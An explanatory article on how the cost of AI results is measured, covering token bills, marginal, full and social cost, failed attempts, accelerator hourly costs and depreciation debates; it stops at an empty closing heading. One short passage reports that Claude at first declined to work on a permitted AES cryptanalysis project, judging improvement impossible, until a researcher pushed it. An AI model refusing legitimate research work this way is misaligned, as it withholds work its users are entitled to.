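# The cost of an AI result: what API prices include and what they leave out

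## What can "the cost" of an AI result mean?

When an AI system solves a hard problem, people usually state the cost as a token bill, which is the amount of text the system produced multiplied by a public price. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on several famous mathematical problems, and within 88 hours it had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about ninety years. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, put the cost of the whole effort at $15 million by multiplying the 300 billion tokens OpenAI reported by the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, a different model that OpenAI sells.

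The $15 million is what a customer would have paid GPT-6 Astra's provider for the same number of output tokens. No customer paid it, because OpenAI ran its own model, and Willison adds that outsiders do not know what that model costs to run. A customer who spent that much on Astra might not have received a proof, since the model that found it was not on sale. The figure also doesn't measure how much machine time and electricity OpenAI used, how much it had spent on creating the model, or any expense that people outside the company may have borne. People use the word "cost" for all of these, and the amounts can differ several times over.

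### Tokens, prices and chips

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words, so 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words.

Providers count the tokens a customer sends (input) separately from the tokens the model generates (output). Output includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates to work through a problem before it writes the visible answer. The customer pays for these at the output rate even though they do not appear in the answer, so a three-line answer can be expensive.

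An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The API price, or list price, is the public rate per million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's rates as $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million for input stored from an earlier request, and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's Batch and Flex processing options halve those rates, and Fast mode doubles them. The same 300 billion output tokens would therefore cost $7.5 million with Batch or Flex, $15 million at the standard rate, or $30 million in Fast mode, before any charge for input.

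The price per token also doesn't determine the cost of a task on its own, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and write different amounts of reasoning. A model with a lower rate can therefore cost more for a given job. The $15 million figure applies one model's rate to another model's tokens, so it gives little more than an order of magnitude.

Training is the computation that creates a model, and inference is running the finished model to produce answers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) describes two stages of training. A neural network first learns skills by analysing vast amounts of digital data. Developers then refine it through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which the system works through, say, thousands of maths problems and gets feedback on which methods lead to right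 answers.

Training and inference both run on accelerators, specialised chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units, mostly made by Nvidia) and Google's TPUs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. OpenAI had to pay for this training before any customer used the model.

### Four costs and the questions behind them

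The price is what the buyer pays. It matters to anyone who needs to budget for an answer. A university department choosing between an AI system and a research assistant can compare the system's price with the assistant's salary and ignore the provider's costs.

The marginal cost is the extra cost of producing one more answer, given everything already in place. A provider needs this number to decide whether to take on another job or how large a discount it can offer without losing money. The marginal cost is often close to the serving cost, which is the cost of the hardware time and electricity that the answer uses. The two are equal if the provider has to rent additional chips for the job at its usual rate. Otherwise they can differ, because AI companies commit to much of their hardware long before they know who will use it.

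Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to an airline that leases aircraft. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and an airline starts paying for its planes when they arrive, whether or not anyone flies in them. One more passenger on a half-empty flight costs the airline very little, just as one more query on idle chips costs the provider little beyond electricity.

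An extra answer can also cost a company more than an average one. That may well have been true for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

The full cost is the serving cost plus a share of training, research, staff and other overheads. A provider would have to charge this much, on average, to recover everything it spent. The overheads are substantial. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion covers the final training runs for released models and the experimental runs that prepared for them.

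The cost to society, or social cost, is everything people gave up to produce the answer, whoever paid. It includes the resources in the full cost plus the costs borne by third parties (people who are neither buyer nor seller), such as those who breathe a power station's exhaust or households whose electricity bills rise because the utility has spread the expense of new lines over all its customers.

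Payments that only transfer money do not change the social cost. If investors cover part of a customer's bill, the customer pays less, but the work takes the same amount of chip time. This is a subsidy, meaning any part of a cost that someone other than the buyer bears.

Some third-party costs are hard to express in money. The Straits Times quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who argues that people learn from the effort of solving a problem and compares AI solutions to machines that lift the weights for you at the gym. If Tao is right, mathematics as a field loses some learning each time AI solves a problem, and that loss would be hard to put a dollar figure on. A social cost in dollars is therefore usually partial, and whoever publishes one should list what it includes.

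### Capital, sunk costs and joint costs

Accountants count a running expense, such as electricity or salaries, in full in the month it occurs. A capital expense buys something that lasts, such as a building or a chip, and accountants spread its cost over the years of use, which is called depreciation. If the company spreads the cost evenly, a $30,000 chip that works for five years counts as $6,000 a year.

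The same machines can be recorded as an ongoing expense or more like an investment in equipment, depending on the contract. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and that accounting rules treat such leases more like investments in equipment. Differences in reported "compute costs" between two companies, or between two years at one company, may therefore reflect the type of contract as much as the computing itself.

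A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. Once a model has been trained, its training cost is sunk, so the marginal cost of an answer excludes it. A company with spare capacity can sensibly sell answers at any price above the marginal cost, even if the income will never repay the training, because the training money is spent either way and not selling would earn nothing.

The full cost includes training. A company deciding whether to train its next model needs to know whether the last one paid for itself, and the cost of training the next one is not yet sunk. Two people can therefore disagree about whether to count the same training run, and each can be right about the decision they have in mind.

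A joint cost is a single expense that serves more than one product. A farmer who keeps sheep for wool and meat pays for one field of grass, and examining the grass won't show how much of it went into the wool. Training an AI model is also a joint cost, because one run produces a model that is then used to write emails, correct code, attempt proofs and help build the next model.

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated OpenAI's research and development budget for the year at $15 billion but found "no conceptually clean way" to assign a part of it to GPT-5, the company's main model in the second half of 2025. It was unclear whether to count failed experiments, or the work on earlier reasoning models, which had taught the company things it used in GPT-5. Accountants have several rules for dividing a joint cost, and the rules give different answers.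 A marginal cost can in principle be measured, but a full cost always depends on a choice about how to divide shared costs, so two careful people can arrive at different full costs for the same proof without either making a mistake.

### An invented example

Suppose a company spends $900 million on a model's training, research and staff, and sells 100 trillion output tokens at $10 per million over the model's life. To keep the arithmetic short, input tokens are free. Chip rental and electricity cost $4 per million tokens, and the $900 million, divided evenly over all the tokens sold, adds $9. Pollution and grid expenses that fall on outsiders come to 50 cents per million. A customer uses 100 billion tokens to prove a theorem.

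| Meaning of "cost" | What it contains | Per million tokens | For the proof |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Price | What the customer pays | $10.00 | $1,000,000 |
| Marginal cost | Extra chip time and electricity | $4.00 | $400,000 |
| Full cost | The same, plus a share of the $900 million | $13.00 | $1,300,000 |
| Social cost | Full cost, plus what outsiders bear | $13.50 | $1,350,000 |

If a newspaper reports that the proof cost $1 million, that figure is exactly right as the price. It is two and a half times the marginal cost, $300,000 below the full cost and $350,000 below the social cost. Whether the cost is "understated" depends on which of the four is meant, so the claim can't be checked unless it names one. The company earns $6 on every million tokens over what they cost to serve, but still ends the model's life with a $300 million loss.

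The full cost is the least stable of these numbers because it depends on total token sales. If the company sells 200 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion, the share of overheads falls from $9 to $4.50 per million and the full cost falls from $13 to $8.50, which is below the price. The proof still ran on the same chips for the same number of hours. Because other people may buy some of those tokens months later, the full cost is partly a forecast on the day a result appears.

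The marginal cost also depends on whether the company has idle chips. The figure in the table assumes that it rents extra chips for the job. If the company proves the theorem itself, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes, and uses chips that it has already paid for and would otherwise have left idle, the only extra cost is electricity, perhaps $50,000.

If every chip is busy with paying customers, the company has to turn some of them away to run the proof, and it gives up $1 million in sales. In that case the list price is a good measure of what the proof cost the company, even though no one paid it. To judge whether a token bill overstates the cost of an in-house result, an outsider would need to know how full the data centre was that week, and companies seldom publish that. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic's share-offering documents do not disclose how much of its contracted capacity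 is in use.

Estimates for OpenAI fit the pattern in the table, with a price above the serving cost and below the full cost. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference during GPT-5's four months as its leading model, from August to December 2025. The remaining $2 billion went almost entirely to staff, marketing and administration, and it was less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release.

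These figures are educated guesses from press reports, and the analysts describe their choice of four months of research as illustrative. The $4 billion includes the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free, who accounted for 40% to 50% of inference spending in 2025. For paying customers, the ratio of price to serving cost was therefore probably higher than $6 billion to $4 billion.

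## How is the price of a solved problem worked out?

Pricing a solved problem takes two steps. The first is to multiply the tokens by their rates, which anyone with the usage log can do. The second is to decide how many failed attempts to include in the total, which can change the price by a factor of a hundred.

### The token bill

The bill adds up each kind of token at its own rate, with text stored from an earlier request counted as cached input:

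bill = fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + (visible answer + reasoning tokens) × output price

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which introduced a set of research-level physics problems for testing models, priced each run this way. Here is an invented request at GPT-6 Astra's list prices:

| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
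| Fresh input | 200,000 | $10 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $1 | $1.80 |
| Visible answer | 20,000 | $50 | $1.00 |
| Reasoning | 180,000 | $50 | $9.00 |
| Total | 2,200,000 | | $13.80 |

The reasoning tokens make up 8% of the tokens and 65% of the bill.

Cached input matters most for agents, which are models that work over many turns, running code or reading files in between. The software resends the whole history on each turn. If an agent adds 5,000 tokens to its history on each of 100 turns, the history ends up at 500,000 tokens, but the software has sent about 25 million. That would cost about $250 at Astra's full input rate, but about $30 if the provider charges the cached rate for everything the model has seen before. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Over a long run on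 that service, the history grew about tenfold but the cost per turn grew only about threefold, because cached input is much cheaper.

OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in the output count, while Google reports them separately for its Gemini models (*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, 2026). Someone who prices a Gemini run from the output count alone may therefore miss the largest item on the bill.

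Customers also have to trust the provider's token count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging per token gives a provider a financial incentive to overstate its token count, and that customers can't prove or even know when this happens. The paper proposes charging by the number of characters instead. That would help with the visible answer, but customers can't count the characters of reasoning that the provider keeps hidden.

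### Why list prices predict bills poorly

A model with a lower list price can cost more to use, although buyers often assume that cheaper tokens mean a cheaper answer. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight models by list price (the input rate plus the output rate) and by what they actually cost on each of nine sets of tasks, with about 11,900 questions in all. In 55 of 252 comparisons between two models, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more.

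For example, the list price by this measure was $3.50 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But the full set of tasks cost $643 on Gemini 3 Flash and $527 on GPT-5.2, because Gemini 3 Flash generated about 209 million reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 about 34 million. At output rates of $3 and $14 per million, those tokens alone cost $626 and $477. On one lottery question from a school mathematics competition, both models reached the right answer by nearly the same route, but Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461.

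Chen and colleagues summarised the mismatch between list price and actual cost with Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree. Eight models form 28 pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by 28. Perfect agreement gives 1. The average τ was 0.563, which means about six of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order. When the researchers recalculated every bill as if reasoning tokens were free, τ rose to 0.873, with fewer than two pairs wrong. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from how much the models reason. List prices still put about 78% of the pairs in the right order, so a buyer who used them to pick the cheaper of two models would be wrong about one time in five.

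The study's largest reversal, a factor of 28, is weaker evidence than its size suggests because it compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without extended reasoning. Among models that all reasoned at length, the study still found a sixfold reversal.

In a revised version from May 2026, Chen and colleagues added tasks for agents and found reversals in 32% of comparisons. The cost of an agent's work also varies with the number of turns, and one model may take ten times as many as another on the same job. Differences in reasoning and turns can also cancel out a difference in token price. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as those of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, found that the two models cost about the same on its coding tasks at maximum effort.

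The cost of running one model on one question varies from run to run. When Chen and colleagues gave three models the same competition questions six times each, the most expensive run of a question cost on average 2.6 times as much as the cheapest, and in the worst case 9.7 times as much. A token bill reported for a single run is therefore one sample from a range of possible costs.

### Failed attempts

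The cost so far is for one attempt, which may fail. Suppose each attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Let N be the expected number of attempts needed to get a solution. You always make the first attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and you have to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The expected cost of a solution is therefore c/p.

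If an attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds 20% of the time, a solution costs $5,000 on average, but the amount varies widely. One buyer in five succeeds at the first attempt and pays $1,000. About one in three still has no solution after spending $5,000. A buyer who wants at least a 90% chance of a solution has to budget for 11 attempts, or $11,000.

The c in the formula has to be an average over failed runs as well as successful ones. When there is a spending limit, failed runs usually cost more, because a successful run stops when it finds the answer and a failed one continues until it reaches the limit.

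In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use this formula to compare models. They run a model several times on the same problem to estimate p, multiply its token counts by the token prices to get c, and call c/p the model's cost-of-pass. This is infinite if the model never succeeds, so they include a human expert to keep the comparison finite. They estimate the expert's cost from the time a problem takes and the going hourly rate. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest cost among the models and the expert.

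The model with the cheapest tokens did not always have the lowest cost per solved problem. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, OpenAI's o3-mini cost $2.03 per problem and the smaller GPT-4o mini cost $14.67, with the expert stepping in wherever that was cheaper. On adding two-digit numbers, GPT-4o mini cost about a twentieth as much as o3-mini. Both models are old now, but the pattern should hold for newer ones, with a stronger model worth paying for when a weaker one would mostly fail.

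The expert baseline works for competition problems because Erol and colleagues can assume that a qualified person nearly always gets the answer. It doesn't work for open research problems, because you can't hire someone at a known hourly rate who is nearly certain to solve one.

When the success rate p is close to 1, dividing by it barely changes the price. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of the 30 AIME problems of 2026 and included every failed call in the total cost. With effort explicitly set to high, the model got 139 of 150 answers right at about 8.0 cents a call, or 8.7 cents per correct answer. On open problems p can be a few per cent, and then it affects the price more than any other factor.

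Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, in runs that cost $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. But Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 per attempt divided by a 3% success rate.

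They then made further attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each successful attempt |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the other 63 conjectures, Astra attempted 56 between two and five times each, 172 attempts in all, and solved none.

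These results cast some doubt on the assumption that attempts are independent. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so for those two the expected cost was a couple of hundred dollars. For most of the others it may be infinite, at least with this model and budget. The $10,000 is therefore the average cost of getting *some* solution from a list like this one. A mathematician who cares about one particular conjecture can't use it as a budget, because 33 attempts won't help if the model can't solve that problem.

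### When only successes are published

In the same experiment, the cheapest successful runs for the five solved conjectures cost about $1,600 in total. All 14 successful runs together cost about $4,600. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all attempts, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. A company that published the five proofs with only the cost of the cheapest successful run for each would be reporting accurate figures, but their total would be about 140 times smaller than the cost of the whole search.

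Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao raised this problem: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call an announced solution a numerator without a denominator, because nobody outside the company knows how many problems it tried.

Research papers sometimes leave out failures too, usually openly. *h1* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems, reports the cost of a successful attempt so that readers can compare it with earlier published results. The cost comparison omits one Erdős problem because every attempt on it failed. Under c/p, that problem would have raised the average.

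*OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. It reports an average cost per solved conjecture of $6 to $10, depending on the model, and a maximum of $47. The maximum is just under the limit, which suggests that these figures cover only the successful runs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the conjectures at an average of $10. If all its failed runs reached the $50 limit, the cost per solution including failures would be about $127. This is an upper bound, since some failed runs may have stopped earlier.

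*Eureka* reports token charges of 17 cents per problem, including every failed attempt, on PutnamBench, a collection of 672 university competition problems. It solved 670 of them, so money was spent without a solution on only two problems.

### The HAWK attack and OpenAI's ten problems

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours, and Anthropic estimates the API cost at about $100,000.

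The estimate is for the full discovery process, so it should include dead ends within the project, such as when one of the agents that found the key idea initially rejected it as infeasible. Anthropic did not give the token count or rates behind the figure, so outsiders can't check the calculation. It also didn't say how many other schemes the model had attacked without success. If one such project in five succeeds, the expected cost per successful attack is $500,000.

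OpenAI's figure is far smaller. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions that an internal version of Astra found to ten problems, most of them open for well over a decade. The paper puts the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000 at Sol's API rates.

Willison took that sentence to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, while Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* gives $2,000 as the total. OpenAI's wording supports the total, so the average is about $200 per problem, though some of the ten may have cost much more and others much less.

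The choice of Sol's rates also affects the price, because Astra did the work. At Astra's own rates, OpenAI's ten solutions would have cost closer to $4,000, or $400 each. Adamczewski and Bloom had the same problem because Astra had no public price when they tested it. Their software metered its spending at Sol's rates, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 had really used $545 to $572.

OpenAI described the ten results as "a selection" and said nothing about problems the model had failed to solve, as Willison noticed at the time. The phrase "needed to find solutions" could cover only the successful runs or everything OpenAI spent on these ten problems, and it almost certainly excludes spending on problems that are not on the list. An average of $400 is close to the average of about $330 for Astra's successful runs on the Erdős conjectures, which makes it more likely, but not certain,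 that OpenAI counted only successful runs.

In Adamczewski and Bloom's experiment, successful runs accounted for about 2% of the spending. If the same were true of OpenAI's search, the $2,000 would imply total spending of about $100,000 at Sol's rates. OpenAI may have had a much better success rate or chosen its problems more carefully, but only OpenAI can tell. For its September run, the company did count the tokens for every problem it attempted, including those it didn't solve.

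### What the token bill leaves out

These figures are usually incomplete even as token bills, because they tend to omit the pilot runs in which people find out how to set up the task. Anthropic's announcement describes a second result, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, that also cost roughly $100,000. In the first runs, Claude wouldn't work on the problem because it held that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher had to prompt it to look for new ideas, and Claude then rewrote the software that directed its agents. Anthropic doesn't say whether the $100,000 includes those early runs.

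The price also leaves out people's time. One Anthropic researcher worked with Claude on HAWK over a week. The AES project needed little direction, with only three substantive prompts over its most productive three days, but two researchers spent nearly a month checking the result. Anthropic estimates that learning the cryptography, validating the claim and writing the paper took several hundred hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, 320 hours would cost $48,000, about half the token bill. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it works.

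Formal verification, which means translating a proof into Lean so that a computer can check it, uses additional tokens. OpenAI's $2,000 covers only finding the arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts and write a Lean version of each proof, at a cost OpenAI did not give. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a proof may rely on standard results missing from Lean's mathematical library, and that recreating them can cost more than the argument itself. Their own figures include this work, since they counted a run as a success only if it ended in a Lean proof. Their $218 for Erdős problem 74 therefore covers checking the proof, which OpenAI's $200 does not.

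## What does an hour of AI hardware cost?

Answering a query takes time on a provider's accelerators, so an estimate of serving cost starts from the cost of one chip for one hour. Most of that cost is the purchase price of the machine, which the owner pays upfront, and electricity is a small part. The hourly cost depends mostly on the machine's price, how many years it will earn money, and the share of the time it is busy. The owner has to estimate the last two when buying the machine.

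### From purchase price to hourly charge

Take a machine that costs K and lasts n years. The simplest yearly charge is K divided by n. For $50,000 and six years that comes to $8,333 a year, or 95 cents for each of the year's 8,760 hours. But the company had to get the $50,000 from somewhere, and lenders want interest and shareholders want a return. Let r be the yearly rate they require on average. The company then needs an amount A, the same every year, that repays K with a return of r:

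K = A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)² + … + A/(1+r)ⁿ

Solving for A gives the annual capital charge:

A = K × r(1+r)ⁿ / ((1+r)ⁿ − 1)

Banks use the same formula for mortgage payments. Engineers call the fraction that multiplies K the capital recovery factor. At 10% a year, it is 0.230 for a six-year life and 0.402 for a three-year life. The $50,000 machine costs $11,480 a year, or $1.31 an hour, if it lasts six years, and $20,106 a year, or $2.30 an hour, if it lasts three. Halving the life raises the charge by 75% instead of doubling it, because the company pays the 10% annual cost of capital for fewer years.

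These figures assume that the machine is busy every hour of the year. If it is busy for only a share u of the time (its utilisation), the busy hours have to pay for the idle ones:

hourly cost = (A + other fixed yearly costs) / (8,760 × u) + electricity for one hour

At 60% utilisation, the $1.31 becomes $2.18. The other fixed costs are mainly maintenance and a share of the building.

### One accelerator at 2026 prices

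The $50,000 in the example is close to what a large buyer paid per GPU in mid-2025. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs at about $190,000, or $250,000 with networking and storage, about $31,000 per GPU. The newer GB200 NVL72, a cabinet, or rack, of 72 GPUs that work as one machine, cost $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking and storage, about $54,000 per GPU.

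The next version, the GB300 NVL72, costs more. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) uses purchase orders from August 2026 in which the buyer paid just under $5.0 million per rack, about $3.4 million of it for the GPUs. Connecting and installing the rack in an existing data centre brings the total to about $5.7 million, or $79,000 per GPU. These were small orders, and Data Gravity expects the largest cloud companies to pay less.

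The table below turns those prices into an hourly cost for one GPU, assuming a 10% return and a six-year life. A rack draws about 135 kilowatts, or 1.9 per GPU. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* puts the cost of the building at $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026. The yearly charge is 13% of that, the rate Epoch AI uses for buildings in its model of a large American data centre. Maintenance is 3% of the rack's price a year, as Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) assume in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 14% added for cooling and other overheads; both figures are from Epoch AI.

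| Item | Up-front cost per GPU | Per year | Per hour |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPU | $47,200 | $10,840 | $1.24 |
| Rest of the rack | $22,200 | $5,100 | $0.58 |
| Connection and installation | $9,400 | $2,170 | $0.25 |
| Share of the building, power supply and cooling | $21,200 | $2,750 | $0.31 |
| Maintenance | | $2,080 | $0.24 |
| Electricity | | $1,560 | $0.18 |
| Total | $100,000 | $24,500 | $2.80 |

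The GPU accounts for less than half of the total. The table leaves out staff, land, property tax, storage and the switches that connect racks, so the true total is somewhat higher.

The $2.80 is the cost with no idle time. With idle time and different lives for the rack, an hour of use costs:

| Life of the rack | 90% utilisation | 80% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Six years | $3.09 | $3.45 | $4.54 |
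| Five years | $3.43 | $3.84 | $5.06 |
| Three years | $4.82 | $5.40 | $7.13 |

Data Gravity's own figures are lower, at $2.88 an hour at 80% utilisation and $3.84 at 60%. It spreads the cost evenly over five years, assumes rented space and leaves out the cost of finance.

Data Gravity concludes that utilisation affects the hourly cost more than the choice of useful life. That is true for useful lives of four to six years. At 80% utilisation, shortening the life from six years to four adds 97 cents an hour, while letting utilisation fall to 60% adds $1.09. But a three-year life adds nearly $2, so whether chips last three years or six is the largest uncertainty in the hourly cost.

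In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre full of the older GB200 racks costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including staff, land and taxes. It holds about half a million GPUs, so each one costs about $1.94 for every hour of the year. This is close to the $2.06 that the method in the table gives for a GPU in the same rack. Epoch AI's annual total rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

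### What a megawatt costs to build

Builders usually quote the cost of a data centre per megawatt of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Without that equipment, a data centre in the United States costs $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. The $11.3 million in the table is within that range. Most of the money goes into power supply, backup and cooling, and little into walls and a roof.

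With the equipment included, the total is several times higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 million per megawatt, of which $30 million (68%) is for computing hardware and $14 million is for everything else, including land and labour. Groww puts the hardware share at about 60%, and the brokerage Bernstein puts it at 58%, or $3.4 million of an estimated $5.9 million per GB200 rack. In Alphabet's accounts, as reproduced by EdgarTools, servers and network equipment make up about 60% of technical infrastructure, although those figures include equipment and buildings unrelated to AI.

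Published totals per gigawatt differ more than the shares do. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports about $35 billion from Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thinks Nvidia is anticipating later, more expensive chips. Totals also depend on which power the analyst counts. Epoch AI's $44 billion falls to about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, because cooling and other overheads leave less of that power for servers.

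The building makes up 32% of the up-front cost but only 20% of the yearly cost, because it lasts longer than the chips. With Epoch AI's recovery factors of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, the $30 million of hardware costs $7.2 million a year and the $14 million building costs $1.8 million. *Mind The GAAP Again* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) disputes the assumption that buildings last that long, arguing that data centres now under construction probably can't house Nvidia's next major generation of racks. Data Gravity expects those racks to draw about 250 kilowatts, nearly twice as much as today's. If the building in the table had to pay for itself in six years, like the rack, it would add 24 cents to the hourly cost.

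SpaceX, which also has an AI business, gave a far lower construction cost in a draft of its share-offering documents, then deleted it. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the company built the first two clusters of its Colossus II data centre for $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar doesn't say what the figure covers, but it can't include the chips, which cost about $30 million per megawatt. It almost certainly covers only the building, power and cooling, because the implied benchmark of about $11 million per megawatt is the usual cost of those items.

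This matters for Morningstar's conclusion that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month from Anthropic's monthly payment of $1.25 billion for computing. At $2.7 million per megawatt, one month's payment would cover the construction of about 460 megawatts. The chips for that capacity would cost about $14 billion at Epoch AI's rate, so recovering the whole investment would take about a year, before electricity and staff. SpaceX's lower construction cost would reduce the building's share in the table from 31 cents to about 8 cents, which has little effect on the cost of an hour.

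### How long does a chip last?

A server's accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase price in its accounts. It is supposed to match how long the company expects to use the server, so a company that depreciates its servers over six years is forecasting that it will use them for six years. The economic life is the period in which the server earns enough to be worth having. An hourly cost should use the economic life, but outsiders can only look up the accounting life.

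*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the useful lives that five large buyers assign to their servers in their latest annual reports. The reports don't list GPUs separately, so these lives cover servers and, at most of the companies, network equipment.

| Company | Life of servers | Latest change in the reports | Effect of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Six years, five for some equipment | Some equipment from six to five years, January 2025 | $1.0 billion less profit in 2025 |
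| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment raised to 5.5 years, January 2025 | $2.59 billion more profit in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None | |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None | |
| CoreWeave | Six years | From five to six years, January 2023 | $20 million less expense in 2023 |

Servers used to be depreciated over three or four years. The large cloud companies have lengthened that period since 2020, in most cases more than once. Only Amazon has shortened it, in 2025, and it attributed the change to faster technical progress, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its depreciation period from the same day.

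Critics argue that the longer lives exaggerate profits. A billion dollars of servers costs $167 million a year over six years and $333 million over three, so a company that doubles the assumed life reports $167 million more profit each year on the same revenue. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, that figure assumes that the hardware's true life is close to a replacement cycle of two to three years.

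Depreciation is already large at the useful lives the companies assume. DSHR's Blog cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could together record more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years. Oracle's yearly depreciation could rise from $4 billion in 2025 to $56 billion in 2029. Depreciation starts only when a data centre begins operating, so current profits do not yet reflect the cost of the sites under construction.

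Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates also thinks that the useful life of AI hardware is much shorter than five or six years (Fortune, 2026). He counts an asset as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its depreciation, running costs and cost of capital. That is a good test of whether the machine was worth buying, but it is too strict for deciding when to switch it off, because the purchase price has already been spent. An owner gains from running an old chip as long as the rent exceeds the running costs and no newer chip could make better use of the space and power.

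Even a chip that runs for six years may earn most of its money early. DSHR's Blog compares straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year, with the resale value of a Toyota Camry, which drops by 20% in the first year and more slowly later. Nvidia now brings out a new AI chip every year, and each one tends to pull down the rent on older ones. If rent falls by a fraction d each year, the first year's rent has to be

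R = K × (r + d) / (1 − ((1 − d)/(1 + r))ⁿ)

for the machine to repay its cost. When d is zero, this is the same as the annual capital charge A. For the $50,000 machine with a 10% return, a six-year life and rents that fall by 20% a year, the first year's rent comes to $2.01 an hour and the sixth year's to 66 cents, while the level charge was $1.31. After three years, straight-line accounts would show the machine at $25,000, but its remaining rents would be worth only about $18,500. A six-year life can therefore be correct and the accounts can still understate the cost of an hour on a new chip.

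### The companies' defence

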